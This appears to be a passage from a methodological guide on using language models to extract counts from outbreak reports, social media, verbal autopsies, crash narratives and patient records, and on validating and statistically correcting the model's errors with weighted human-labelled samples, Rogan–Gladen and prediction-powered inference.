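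Separating the events within a report is also difficult. For *Constructing event graph and mining critical paths of Ebola virus disease*, two reviewers found 132 events in 20 WHO reports. The model extracted 118, 94 of which matched the reviewers' events. It also labelled the relationship between events, correctly for 78 of 100 pairs. It mostly erred by confusing one event causing another with one event following another, often when a report described a response after an outbreak update. A ministry that relied on those labels could credit a measure with an effect that the report never mentioned.

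### Turning totals back into new cases

Subtracting the previous running total from the current one doesn't always give the number of new cases. Das and Tanny found several dates on which the difference didn't match the new cases listed in the bulletin. Late reports and corrections could both cause this. Totals can also fall when officials remove cases that tested negative or turned out to be another disease, as they did in the Brazilian and Colombian bulletins behind *Impacts of Zika emergence in Latin America on endemic dengue transmission*. Subtraction would then give a negative number of new cases. The study's researchers instead built high, low and middle versions of each series, which shows readers how much the corrections matter.

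Corrected data can arrive too late for forecasting. During the West African Ebola epidemic, WHO's patient database removed double counting but lagged well behind the daily situation reports. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* therefore used the situation reports for the latest weeks and the database for earlier ones. This is sensible for a forecast, but an analyst who later sees a rise or fall where the sources change should check that it appears in both sources.

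OpenDengue, a collection of more than 56 million dengue cases from 102 countries, follows written rules that address most of these problems. People built it, but a model-built dataset could use the same rules. Clarke, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *A global dataset of publicly available dengue case count data*, convert running totals to new cases, discard exact duplicates and allow only one record for each place and period. When different kinds of source disagree, they prefer the health ministry's figure. When two reports from the same kind of source disagree, they use the higher figure. They also keep the original wording of each case definition beside a standard label of suspected, probable or confirmed.

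Taking the higher figure makes sense when the figures differ because of late reports, since the later count is normally more complete. But if one figure is an extraction error, the rule favours errors that are too high. A model that sometimes records a running total as new cases would produce such errors, so a person should read both reports before applying the rule.

A better form also helps. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) gives the model separate fields for confirmed, probable, suspected and unclassified cases, so it doesn't have to choose one number. Fields for the start and end of the counting period would separate new cases from cumulative totals. A completely filled form may still contain errors. *EpiGIS pro*, a system that uses Claude to extract disease events from news, had a 100% answer rate for diseases, but this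 doesn't show that the answers are right.

All these rules apply only to reported outbreaks. Carlson and colleagues point out that WHO's reports omit a 2015 influenza epidemic in India with more than 30,000 cases, and that Libya has never appeared in a report.

### Social media posts

People may post about an illness before any clinic reports it, so social media could give early warning of outbreaks. Deiner, Deiner and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics*, tested seven models on posts about conjunctivitis (pink eye). They used 1,616 real posts from Twitter/X, forums and YouTube, and 1,152 artificial ones that a program assembled from stock phrases.

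Eye specialists checked GPT-4's judgements about the causes of outbreaks. The model rarely named a cause wrongly (specificity was 83% to 100%, depending on the cause) but missed many that the specialists saw (sensitivity was 32% to 71%). On severity, GPT-4 agreed with the specialists more than they agreed with each other (0.69 against 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement). The specialists disagreed too much to provide a firm standard, so this result is weaker evidence for the model than it seems.

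The test posts were also more likely to mention outbreaks than posts in an ordinary feed. Only 478 of the 43,995 YouTube posts that the team collected contained words about an outbreak or its spread, but those made up half of the YouTube sample. On the full feed, a larger share of the alarms would be false. The team suggests using models to alert health officials to small, early outbreaks, particularly severe ones, so that they can investigate. Counting the posts to estimate infections would be much riskier, since one sick pupil may lead to ten posts or none.

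Other projects use posts to track opinions about health measures. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A suite of large language models for public health infoveillance*, trained models to recognise attitudes to vaccines, testing and other measures. Their largest model averaged 57.9% on 19 English tasks, compared with 50.7% for GPT-4o. On Chinese posts about Covid vaccines, its F1 score was 83.3% for acceptance but only 54.0% for refusal. If a health department used the model to compare the numbers of the two kinds of post, its measurement of acceptance would be fairly good but its measurement of refusal would be poor.

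### Causes of death from interviews with relatives

In places where most people die outside the health system, interviewers ask a relative about the final illness, a method called verbal autopsy. A doctor or a program then assigns a cause of death. Health ministries can use the results to decide which diseases need more money, and researchers use them to study who dies of what.

Fan, Visokay and colleagues (2024), in *From Narratives to Numbers*, tested whether programs could identify the cause of death from a relative's own account, without the usual hour of structured questions. They used adult deaths with clinically validated causes from six sites in India, the Philippines, Tanzania and Mexico, and sorted the causes into five groups. To see how well classifiers would work in a new place, they trained several on five sites and tested them on the sixth. They gave GPT-4 written instructions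 and did not train it on any of the sites.

In Uttar Pradesh, the Indian site that the paper reports in detail, GPT-4 assigned 75% of deaths to the right group, compared with between 55% and 68% for the trained classifiers. The team then estimated how the cause of death varied with age, first with the true causes and then with the predicted ones. The estimated effects of age were far from the true ones with predictions from two of the classifiers, naive Bayes and a support vector machine. They were closer with GPT-4's predictions, but also with those of nearest neighbours, a simple method that had the lowest F1 score of all. A ministry that chose its model by F1 score would therefore have learned little about which one estimated the effects of age accurately.

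The team corrected the estimates with prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of true labels. With true causes for 20% of the deaths, the corrected estimates were close to the true values for both good and bad classifiers. But those true causes came from Uttar Pradesh itself. A country that uses verbal autopsy because few people die in hospital may find it hard to obtain true causes of death. People who die in hospital may also differ from those who die at home.

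The regressions included age but not place, so they don't show how wrong a comparison between regions would be. The errors in Uttar Pradesh give some idea, because most of the misclassified deaths there ended up under non-communicable disease, which includes cancer and stroke. This was the most common group of causes at every site, but its ratio to the second most common group ranged from 5:4 in Pemba, Tanzania, to 6:1 in Mexico.

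Suppose a model wrongly labels 30% of deaths from infections, childbirth and accidents as non-communicable, and 5% of non-communicable deaths as something else. In a district where the true share of non-communicable deaths is 85%, the errors cancel out and the dataset also shows 85%. In a district where the true share is 55%, the dataset shows 66%. A ministry that tested the model only in the first district would find the share correct, and if it then used the model in the second, it would underestimate deaths from the other causes there by about a quarter. *LAVA* (2025), a later project on language models for verbal autopsy, cites statistical work on how such patterns of error also differ between countries.

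GPT-4 did handle missing information well. It returned "unclassified" for 1,503 of 6,763 narratives, and Fan and colleagues read these and found nothing that pointed to a cause of death. In the most common one, the interviewee only thanked the interviewer. The trained classifiers had assigned a cause to these deaths anyway, and the team suspects that this inflated the classifiers' accuracy, since guessing the most common group is often right. But as with the crash narratives, dropping the unclassified deaths (22% of the total) could bias the results.

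### Patient records

Hospitals record some facts about patients in fixed fields but leave many others in doctors' notes and test reports. Companies used to pay trained staff to extract facts from these documents, which limited how many patients a study could include. In November 2025, Mbah, Ho and colleagues published *Assessing Bias in LLM-Extracted Real-World Data*, which examines whether data extracted by language models leads to the same conclusions about inequity as data extracted by staff. The researchers all work for Flatiron Health and used its American cancer database.

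The study covered women with a common form of breast cancer that had spread. Language models extracted clinical facts for 25,055 patients, and people did so for 8,530. The team then estimated hazard ratios, which compare how quickly something happens in two groups. A ratio of 0.89 for biomarker testing, which can guide the choice of drug, means that at any given time, untested Black patients were 11% less likely to get a test than untested White patients.

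| Comparison | Model-extracted | Human-extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Testing: Black and White patients | 0.89 (0.84–0.93) | 0.91 (0.83–0.99) |
| Testing: most and least affluent areas | 1.23 (1.17–1.29) | 1.28 (1.17–1.40) |
| Death: Black and White patients | 1.27 (1.19–1.36) | 1.34 (1.21–1.48) |
| Death: highest- and lowest-income areas | 0.75 (0.70–0.80) | 0.77 (0.69–0.86) |
| Death: rural and other areas | 1.14 (1.08–1.21) | 1.13 (1.02–1.26) |
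| Death: mainly Black and other areas | 1.33 (1.24–1.43) | 1.38 (1.21–1.57) |

The conclusions held in every row. Three of the model-based ratios are nearer to 1 than the human-based ones and three are further away, whereas random errors would tend to pull ratios towards 1. A hospital network deciding whether to improve access to testing for Black patients would reach the same decision from either dataset.

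Mbah and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that the model is fair. They published no error rates for any group, so we don't know whether the model made more mistakes for Black, Latinx or rural patients. The ratios are too imprecise to rule out small differences. If the model missed 3% more of Black patients' tests than of White patients' tests, the ratio for testing would fall from 0.91 to about 0.88, well within the interval from the human readers' data. And if Black patients more often had tests at clinics whose records never reached the database, both the model and the human readers would miss those tests.

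Still, this is one of the better results for a model-built dataset, probably for two reasons. Doctors need to know a patient's test results and treatment, so they usually write them down. Finding these facts in the documents is also a more definite task than judging a parent's ambitions or the severity of an outbreak. The larger number of patients narrowed the intervals too, which is a gain as long as the errors stay small and even.

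Finding out which groups have more errors requires comparing individual values, and the existing records may not be accurate enough for that. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* tested a model on radiation oncology notes. The model's values matched the routine data 83.8% of the time, but people who reviewed the routine data found that about 7.5% of its values were wrong. A model that made no mistakes would therefore have scored only about 92.5%. If the routine data are less accurate for some groups, even a perfect model would appear to make more errors for those groups.

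### Prevalence figures from memory

Asking a chatbot how common a disease is takes much less time than building a dataset. In late 2023, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested the accuracy of such answers (*Evaluating the Accuracy of Responses by Large Language Models*, 2025). They asked three chatbots 21 questions about how many Americans had, or newly developed, high blood pressure, diabetes, laryngeal cancer or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a rare nerve disease. They asked each question twice, on different days.

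GPT-4 gave an acceptable answer 76% of the time, Google's Bard 50% and GPT-3.5 45%. GPT-4's two answers to the same question agreed 71% of the time. For the rare diseases, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 73% to 15%. Nine of the 65 different references that Bard supplied didn't exist.

The researchers work at the drug company Sanofi, which uses such figures to help show whether a medicine causes harm. They compare the number of patients who fell ill after taking the medicine with the number they would expect to fall ill anyway. The test accepted answers within 10% of the correct figure, which could be too loose for this purpose. If 100 cases would occur anyway but the chatbot's figure leads researchers to expect 90, a harmless drug will appear to cause 11% more cases than expected.

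All three chatbots are now obsolete, but the 2026 NaijaFacts test found the same weakness in newer models, especially for Nigerian statistics. Zhu and colleagues raised GPT-4's accuracy to 89.5% by giving it documents that contained the answers, but an epidemiologist had to find those documents first.

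## Drawing a validation sample and measuring the error

Many published projects give little evidence of how often their model was wrong. For *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched eight leading journals for papers that used a language model to measure a social concept, such as whether a post is offensive. They found 27, containing 50 measurement tasks. The papers reported no check for 8 of the tasks and compared the model's answers with people's answers for only 30. In one case, the human labels covered 50 of 68,000 posts.

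Published advice also often disregards validation. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers that tested language models as labellers or gave guidance on using them. Of these, 85 recommended the models, at least under some conditions, and 48 of the 85 disregarded validation.

A model's scores on public tests don't show how often it will err on the analyst's dataset because, as Ludwig and colleagues point out, performance can differ unpredictably between tasks that look alike. The analyst needs a validation sample of records drawn from the actual dataset with known probability and labelled by people. The steps below use the transport ministry's 100,000 crash records again. The model flagged 4,740 of them as cyclist crashes, including 1,800 of the 2,000 that actually were.

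### Write the rules first

The ministry first has to decide what counts as a cyclist crash. Someone may have been pushing a bicycle across the road, riding an electric scooter, or standing in a shop when a car hit their parked bicycle. A human reader would probably ask the ministry how to classify these cases, but a model will label each one yes or no.

*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares the rules of four well-known projects that record protests. One includes labour strikes, which another excludes. One requires at least three participants and leaves out protests where the protesters turn violent, while another has no minimum and includes violence. If a newspaper reports that angry youths smashed shop windows, two careful readers following different rules can correctly reach different answers about whether to record a protest.

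In their simulations, incomplete rules biased the results, and neither a more accurate model nor a later statistical correction could remove the bias, because the human labels contained the same mistake. Yet in 29 of the 50 tasks that Desai and colleagues examined, the researchers described the concept with a single word or short phrase. Only four prompts spelled out what to include and exclude. The prompt need not contain every rule, since detailed definitions sometimes make a model's answers worse. But the people who check the answers must have all the rules.

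Small ambiguities can matter too. *Application of Machine Learning to Auto-Code Injury Data in the e-CHIRPP System*, about Canadian injury records, describes coders who disagreed on whether an injury at a building's entrance happened indoors or outdoors. Two readers can find most of these ambiguities by trying the draft rules on fifty or so records and discussing every disagreement. After that, the rules should stay fixed.

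### Keep the test records apart

Analysts usually improve a prompt by running it on some labelled records, looking at the mistakes and changing the wording. They then can't use those records to measure how accurate the final prompt is. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts on 100 records, and each prompt is really 90% accurate but makes its mistakes on different records. The best of the 20 will appear about 95% accurate by luck.

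The ministry should therefore label one set of records for developing the prompt and another for testing it. A good example is *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a plan for a program that finds patients who may have a connective-tissue disorder. Its researchers will choose their final model using other data and run it on the locked test records only once. If the ministry changes its prompt because the test result was disappointing, it needs new test records.

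### Choose which records to read

The sample should come from everything the dataset is supposed to describe, including documents that an earlier filter discarded. If some records can't be sampled, the ministry should report how many. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Estimating Uncoded Crash Factors with Tabular Foundation and System One Models*, worked with 5.6 million Texas crashes but limited their estimates to the 89.6% that had coordinates and a narrative of more than 40 characters. They reported the remaining crashes separately. These were less severe on average but still included 997 fatal ones.

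The simplest design is to draw records at random. In a random sample of 1,000, the ministry would expect only about 20 cyclist crashes. If the model found 18 of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% interval from about 68% to 99%, so the model might miss anywhere from one cyclist crash in a hundred to about one in three. The other 980 records would still give a precise estimate of specificity.

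A common alternative is to read 500 flagged and 500 unflagged records. About 190 of the flagged ones would be cyclist crashes, which gives a precision of 38%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. But the 200 missed crashes are among 95,260 unflagged records, so a sample of 500 would contain only about one. About one such sample in three would contain none, making it seem that the model had missed nothing.

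This design also gives a badly wrong sensitivity if the analyst adds up the labels without weighting them. With 190 correct flags and one missed crash, the result is 190 / 191, or 99.5%. In Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024), *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, a program flags 100 of 1,100 patients as having a disease. Doctors check 50 flagged patients and find 49 with the disease, then check 50 unflagged patients and find 3. The raw sensitivity is 49 / 52, or 94%. But the 50 unflagged patients represent 1,000, while the 50 flagged patients represent only 100. The program therefore probably found about 98 people with the disease and missed about 60, which gives a sensitivity of 98 / 158, or 62%.

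Even the corrected sensitivity is much less certain than the paper's 95% interval of 55% to 68% suggests. The paper's interval for the unflagged patients is that between 2% and 16% of them have the disease, so the program could have missed anywhere from 21 to 162 people. Its sensitivity could be as low as 38% or as high as 82%.

### Look where the missed cases are likely to be

To measure sensitivity, the ministry should read more of the unflagged records that are likely to be mistakes. Many models can give a score for how likely each record is to be a cyclist crash, and a keyword search can find unflagged narratives with words such as "bike" or "pedal". Suppose these methods pick out 2,000 unflagged records, which contain 160 of the 200 missed crashes. The ministry could then divide its 1,000 readings like this:

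| Group | Records | Read | Cyclist crashes found | Each record read stands for | Estimated cyclist crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,740 | 200 | 76 | 23.7 | 1,801 |
| Unflagged, with a cycling word or a fairly high score | 2,000 | 300 | 24 | 6.7 | 160 |
| All others | 93,260 | 500 | 0 | 186.5 | 0 |

The fifth column gives each group's weight, the number of records in the group divided by the number read. The weighted estimate of sensitivity is 1,801 / 1,961, or 92%, close to the true 90%. An unweighted estimate would be 76 / 100, which is too low because the ministry deliberately searched for mistakes. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) also fixes the number of records per group before anyone sees a label, because reading until enough mistakes turn up can bias the result.

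The last row is still a problem. Even with no cyclist crashes found in 500 records, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. That would mean 560 missed crashes among the 93,260 and a sensitivity of only 71%. To bring that limit down to 100 crashes, people would have to read about 2,800 of these records. It takes less work to use evidence that the model didn't have. If an officer ticked the cyclist box on a crash that the model didn't flag, that record should go into the second group before anyone draws the sample.

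Australia's central bank used this kind of design to test how well programs could find passages about wages or labour in notes of its meetings with firms. Gray, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, divided the passages into ten bands by the model's score and read 60 from each. In their simulation, this cut the typical error in the estimated sensitivity from 3.4 percentage points to 1.4, compared with 600 passages drawn at random. (The paper calls these figures variances, but they are the right size for standard deviations.)

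The paper's appendix describes weighting each band's F1 score and adding up the results. This method is unreliable because the lowest band holds about 70% of the passages but almost none of them are about wages, so its F1 score means very little. The analyst should weight each band's counts of correct flags, false alarms and missed cases, add them up across the bands, and calculate F1 from the totals.

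The model's scores can guide sampling even if they aren't accurate probabilities. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, sorted records into groups and, within each group, favoured those the model was less sure about. On images of handwritten digits, where the model was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 chosen at random. The gain was much smaller on most of their other datasets, and it can disappear if the scores are only weakly related to the model's mistakes.

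Researchers sometimes choose test records by judgement, without known selection probabilities. In *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, a study of police narratives, some categories were rare, so the team used models' labels on 4,000 random narratives to guide its choice of test records. A hand-picked set can be good for comparing models, but researchers can't calculate weights for it afterwards, so they can't use it to estimate sensitivity for the whole collection.

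### Have two people label each record

Two trained people should separately label every sampled record, using the source text and the written rules. They shouldn't see the model's answer, because it could influence theirs. The records should be in random order, so that the labelers can't guess which ones the model flagged. Rafe and Das had two or three people judge each narrative without seeing the model's output.

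The ministry should also report how well the readers agreed, using Cohen's kappa or a similar measure. For six of the tasks in the journal survey, the paper gave no such measure for the reference data.

An expert can then settle the disagreements, but some of the agreed labels need checking too. Suppose the two readers agree on 960 of the 1,000 records. The expert could decide the other 40 and also review 96 of the agreed ones, chosen at random. If two of those 96 were wrong, about 20 of the 960 probably would be, which is a lot in a sample with only 100 cyclist crashes. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, show how to use labels that an expert has only partly reviewed. Their method allows the expert to concentrate on disagreements, as long as every kind of record has a known, nonzero chance of review.

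### Report errors by field and by group

An average over all fields can hide a large error in one of them, so the ministry should report the error and the answer rate for each field separately. It should do the same for any districts, years or groups of people it plans to compare.

This affects how large the sample needs to be. Suppose the model's sensitivity is 90% in one district and 60% in another. With 20 cyclist crashes from each, the 95% intervals would be about 68% to 99% and 36% to 81%, so the ministry couldn't be sure that the districts differed. With 100 from each, they would be about 82% to 95% and 50% to 70%. The width of each interval depends on the number of true cases in that group, so a large total doesn't help if nearly all the cases come from one district. Even with 400 narratives, Rafe and Das had to pool the factors for which people had confirmed fewer than 20 cases.

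Results also need a simple baseline for comparison. One is to give the most common answer every time, which matched the official Arkansas codes more often than any of the language models that Bharati and colleagues tested. Another is a keyword search. At the Australian central bank, the comparison with the consensus of three experts came out like this:

| Method | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
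| One of the experts | 99% | 91% | 95% |
| Keyword list | 89% | 97% | 93% |
| Language model | 96% | 73% | 83% |

The language model was small and old, and the bank's economists had helped build the keyword list, so a current model might well outperform the keyword search. But the notes follow a template and use predictable vocabulary for the topic, as crash reports do for bicycles, so the ministry should try a keyword search before paying for anything more elaborate. The expert's score also shows that 100% agreement with the consensus isn't a realistic target.

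### When the official codes are wrong

Using existing official codes as reference labels can misstate a model's accuracy, because the codes can contain errors too. Suppose officers failed to tick the cyclist box for 300 of the 2,000 cyclist crashes. Measured against their codes, a model that made no mistakes would have a precision of 85%, while one that missed the same 300 crashes would get a perfect score.

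For Texas, Rafe and Das estimate that police narratives mention phone use in 15,074 injury crashes, while the coded field records it in 7,340. They also report that an earlier blind review found speeding in the narratives of only about half the crashes that officers had marked as speeding-related. A code can differ from the narrative without being wrong, because Texas tells officers to treat contributing factors as their opinion and to record portable breath test results only in the narrative.

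Codes can also depend on who assigns them. Manufacturers in the United States choose the codes for reports of faulty medical devices. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* describes a project in which a model recoded the reports without seeing the manufacturers' choices. A disagreement between the model and a manufacturer doesn't show which code is wrong.

To find out, people have to read the records where the model and the code disagree, and a random selection of those where they agree. Rafe and Das drew 600 more narratives, each with a known probability of selection, to check their estimates for 15 factors. All 15 estimates agreed with the human labels within the margin of error.

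### When experts disagree

Experts may not agree with the codes or with each other. In *Accuracy is Not Agreement* (Bhagat, Shihab and Sharma, 2025), four experts with at least five years' experience decided whether 50 Iowa crashes were related to an intersection. Their answers matched the official codes between 49% and 67% of the time, while the best of the main models trained on those codes matched them 83% of the time. The model may have matched more often simply because it learned how Iowa's officers fill in the form, so its higher score doesn't show that it is more accurate than the experts.

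We can't tell from the paper who was right. It gives several different kappas for agreement among the experts, from 0.20 to 0.58, and 50 narratives are too few for a precise comparison.

When experts still disagree after discussing the rules, a majority vote hides their disagreement. The ministry could instead publish two counts, one that includes the disputed crashes and one that leaves them out. If a policy looks worthwhile under only one count, the ministry needs to refine the definition before it works on the model.

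### Estimating errors without a trusted reference

Latent class analysis estimates error rates when no label can be trusted completely. It treats the true answer as unknown and infers those rates from the pattern of agreement among several raters.

Suppose a language model, a keyword search and a human reader each answer yes or no for every record. The shares of the eight possible combinations of answers add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers. There are seven unknowns: the true share of cases, and the sensitivity and specificity of each rater. If the raters make mistakes independently, the analyst can solve for all seven. Two raters provide only three numbers for five unknowns. Adding a second group of records with a different share of cases gives six numbers for six unknowns, but only if each rater's error rates are the same in both groups.

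In *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach for assessing the accuracy*, Denis-Robichaud, Carabin and colleagues (2026) used this method on 443 Canadian tweets about Covid measures. Their seven raters were GPT-4o mini, a keyword filter and five paid online workers. The tweets came from two periods, before and after most adults could get a vaccine. For tweets about vaccination, the team estimated that sensitivity was 88% for the language model and 80% for the keyword filter, and that specificity was similar for both.

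The assumption that raters make independent mistakes is hard to defend, because they all read the same tweets and are likely to misclassify the same ones. If three raters all missed the same 200 cyclist crashes and found the other 1,800, the analysis would put the total at 1,800 and each rater's sensitivity at 100%. Denis-Robichaud and colleagues therefore allowed the raters' mistakes to be correlated, which is more realistic but makes the results depend more on the statistical model.

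Their results for masks show why this matters. The estimated sensitivity was 70% for the keyword filter, 73% for the language model and 67% to 73% for the five workers, although the workers agreed with each other almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.89). With so few false alarms, these estimates imply that roughly 220 to 240 of the 443 tweets were about masks, but the filter flagged 156 and the language model 175. Nearly all the raters would have had to miss many of the same tweets. That is possible, but someone should look for those tweets before relying on the estimates.

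The method is most useful for questions such as the tone of a post, where even experts can't give a firm answer. For identifying bicycles in crash reports, careful reading under good rules is simpler and more convincing.

### Test again for a new year, language or region

A validation result applies to the records the sample came from. Precision is especially risky to reuse, because it depends on how common the cases are. Suppose the ministry had tested its model only in a city where 10% of crashes involve a cyclist. With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision there would be 77%, compared with 38% nationally. Applying the city's figure to the 4,740 flagged records would suggest that about 3,650 were cyclist crashes, twice the true number.

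Sensitivity and specificity carry over better, but they change when the style or content of the writing changes. In Texas, very short or missing narratives are concentrated in 2017 to 2019, before the state changed its crash report form, so a test on records from 2021 could overstate accuracy for the earlier years. Word meanings can also shift in social media posts, where "sick" can describe an illness or express approval.

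The Canadian test included only tweets found with English keywords, and 20 of the 443 came from Québec. A health agency that used the same model on French posts would have almost no evidence of how well it worked on them. The agency would need a new sample labelled by people who read French, even if it translated the rules.

For a dataset that keeps growing, the ministry can label a small new batch every few months, as Marsigli and Lopez de Haro propose. When only the model changes, the ministry can run the new version on the old validation sample without paying for new labels. The weights remain valid because they depend on how the ministry chose the records. But the new estimate can be less precise, because a cyclist crash that the old version found and the new one misses may belong to a group from which people read few records.

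## Correcting an estimate with the validation sample

Once the ministry has measured its model's errors, it can correct the count as well as warn readers about the errors. One method uses the model's sensitivity and specificity to estimate the true count from the model's count. Another adjusts the model's estimate by adding the average difference between the human labels and the model's. Either can remove the bias, but the result may be less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

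### Working backwards from the error rates

The ministry's model flagged 4.74% of 100,000 crash records, when 2% involved a cyclist. The Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978, takes the equation for the observed share and solves it for the true one:

p = (p_obs + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With a specificity of 0.97, the model would flag 3% of the records even if none involved a cyclist. Subtracting that from 4.74% leaves 1.74 percentage points. Each percentage point of true cases adds 0.87 points to the flagged share, so the ministry divides 1.74 by 0.87 and estimates that 2.0% of the records involved a cyclist.

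The correction recovers the true share only because the example uses the exact error rates. If the ministry took specificity to be 0.975 instead of 0.97, the formula would give 2.6%, or about 560 extra crashes. A random validation sample of 2,000 records would measure specificity to within about 0.75 percentage points, and over that range the corrected share runs from 1.1% to 2.8%. Sensitivity matters much less here, since taking it to be 0.80 instead of 0.90 would give 2.3%.

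The formula can return a negative share, as it would if the ministry took specificity to be 0.95. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points made by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs in the validation set (3.2%), so the researchers set the corrected share to zero wherever it matched fewer than 3.2% of pairs. Because that estimate is based on only three mistakes, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%.

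The corrected estimate is also unstable when the model is poor, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, because the denominator is then close to zero. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the formula would divide by 0.2 and multiply any error in the numerator by five.

Comparisons between groups are even harder because each group needs its own error rates. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes an experiment in which an automatic scorer measured a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two conditions. Correcting each condition separately reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. The scorer's original result was unreliable, but the corrected one is too uncertain to show which condition had the higher rate.

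The error rates must also hold for the records that the ministry is correcting. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that rates from a convenient set of test records will produce the wrong correction if harder records carry more weight in the estimate.

### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference takes the model's average over all records and adds the average human-minus-model difference in the validation sample. It doesn't need separate figures for sensitivity and specificity.

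In a random sample of 2,000 crash records, people would typically find 40 cyclist crashes. The model would correctly flag 36 of them and wrongly flag about 59 other crashes, for a total of about 95. The human share is 2.0% and the model's is 4.74%, so the human share minus the model's is −2.74 percentage points. Adding this difference to the model's 4.74% for all 100,000 records gives a corrected estimate of 2.0%.

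The sample alone had already given 2.0%, so the model is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) splits the variance of the corrected estimate into two parts, one from the model's average and one from the human-minus-model differences. The formula for yes-or-no labels in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives these figures for the ministry:

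- For the human labels alone, the variance is 0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000. Its square root times 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 0.6 percentage points.
- For the corrected estimate, the model's average contributes 0.0474 × 0.9526 / 100,000, which is negligible.
- The differences contribute (0.0314 − 0.0274²) / 2,000, where 0.0314 is the share of records that the model labels wrongly and 0.0274 is its net overcount. The margin for the corrected estimate is therefore 0.8 points.

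The correction has made the estimate less precise, because the corrected estimate depends on how many of the model's mistakes happen to fall in the sample. Suppose the sample contains 15 more false alarms than usual, and the model flags 110 of the sample's records, or 5.5%. The human share is still 2.0%, but the corrected estimate falls to 2.0 + 4.74 − 5.5, or 1.2%.

With cases this rare, the basic correction improves on the human labels alone only if the model makes fewer mistakes than a rule that labels every crash "no". That rule would be wrong for 2% of the crashes, while the ministry's model is wrong for 3.1%.

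The remedy is to give the model less weight. *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the model's contribution by a number, λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible:

estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (model's share of all records − model's share of the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. The best value for the ministry is about 0.37, close to the model's precision of 38%, since each flag corresponds on average to only about 0.38 of a cyclist crash. With this value, the estimate from the unlucky sample would be 1.7% instead of 1.2%. Fan and colleagues extended this version to several categories at once for their verbal autopsies.

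| Method, with 2,000 random human labels | Estimate | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 4.74% | 0.1 |
| Human labels alone | 2.0% | 0.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.0% | 0.9 |
| Basic prediction-powered correction | 2.0% | 0.8 |
| Correction with tuned weight | 2.0% | 0.5 |

The tuned correction narrows the margin about as much as 950 extra human labels would. A better model would narrow it more. If specificity were 0.99, the margin would be 0.5 points with the basic correction and 0.4 with the tuned one. Choosing carefully which records people read can help even more. The grouped sample in the previous section would give a margin of roughly 0.4 points from only 1,000 readings.

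Prediction-powered inference needs a validation sample drawn from the same records that the estimate covers. Suppose the ministry drew its sample in a city where 10% of crashes involve a cyclist. The model would flag 11.7% of the records there, which is 1.7 points too high, and subtracting 1.7 points from the share flagged nationally would give 3.0%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 2.0% if sensitivity and specificity were the same in the city as elsewhere, so it is the better choice when the ministry has to use error rates from another place or year.

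### Correcting a regression

To estimate the effect of a cycle lane, the ministry needs to correct the model's errors separately for crashes before and after the lane opened. In the earlier example, better police descriptions turned a true fall into an apparent rise, from 4.140% to 4.305%. In a sample labelled by people, the human share minus the model's share would average −2.140 points before the opening and −2.805 points after. Adding these differences to the model's estimates gives the true shares, 2.0% and 1.5%.

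Ludwig and colleagues describe the same idea for any linear regression with the model's label as the outcome. The analyst runs the regression on the model's labels, runs it again on the model's errors in the validation sample, and subtracts the second set of coefficients from the first. (Their printed formula has a plus sign, but the text correctly says to subtract.)

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a more flexible method, design-based supervised learning. It first uses the human labels to train a small statistical model that predicts what a person would say about each record, given the language model's label and other known facts. Each record then gets an adjusted value:

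adjusted value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of being read

The second part applies only to records that people have read. In the grouped sample, people read 200 of the 4,740 flagged crashes, so each had a 4.2% chance of selection. If the prediction is 0.38 for every flagged crash, the unread ones keep that value. A crash that people confirmed as a cyclist crash gets a value of 15.1, and one that they rejected gets −8.6. These values make no sense for individual crashes, but across the group they add up to about 1,800, the true number of cyclist crashes. The analyst uses all these values as the outcome in an ordinary regression.

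The method trains the predictor on one part of the human-labelled sample and applies it to another, so that a record's own label doesn't influence its prediction. A bad predictor makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it in large samples. The method does require that every record had a known, nonzero chance of being selected for human labelling, so a ministry that sampled only 2025 crashes can't use it to correct an estimate for 2026.

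### Newer variants

The standard methods treat the human labels as correct. When an expert has reviewed only part of a sample, Chew and Williams predict the expert's decisions from the readers' labels and correct those predictions using the reviewed records. They then use the corrected predictions to correct the language model's output. In their tests, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert-reviewed labels. The method can't correct the expert's mistakes, because it treats the expert's decisions as the truth.

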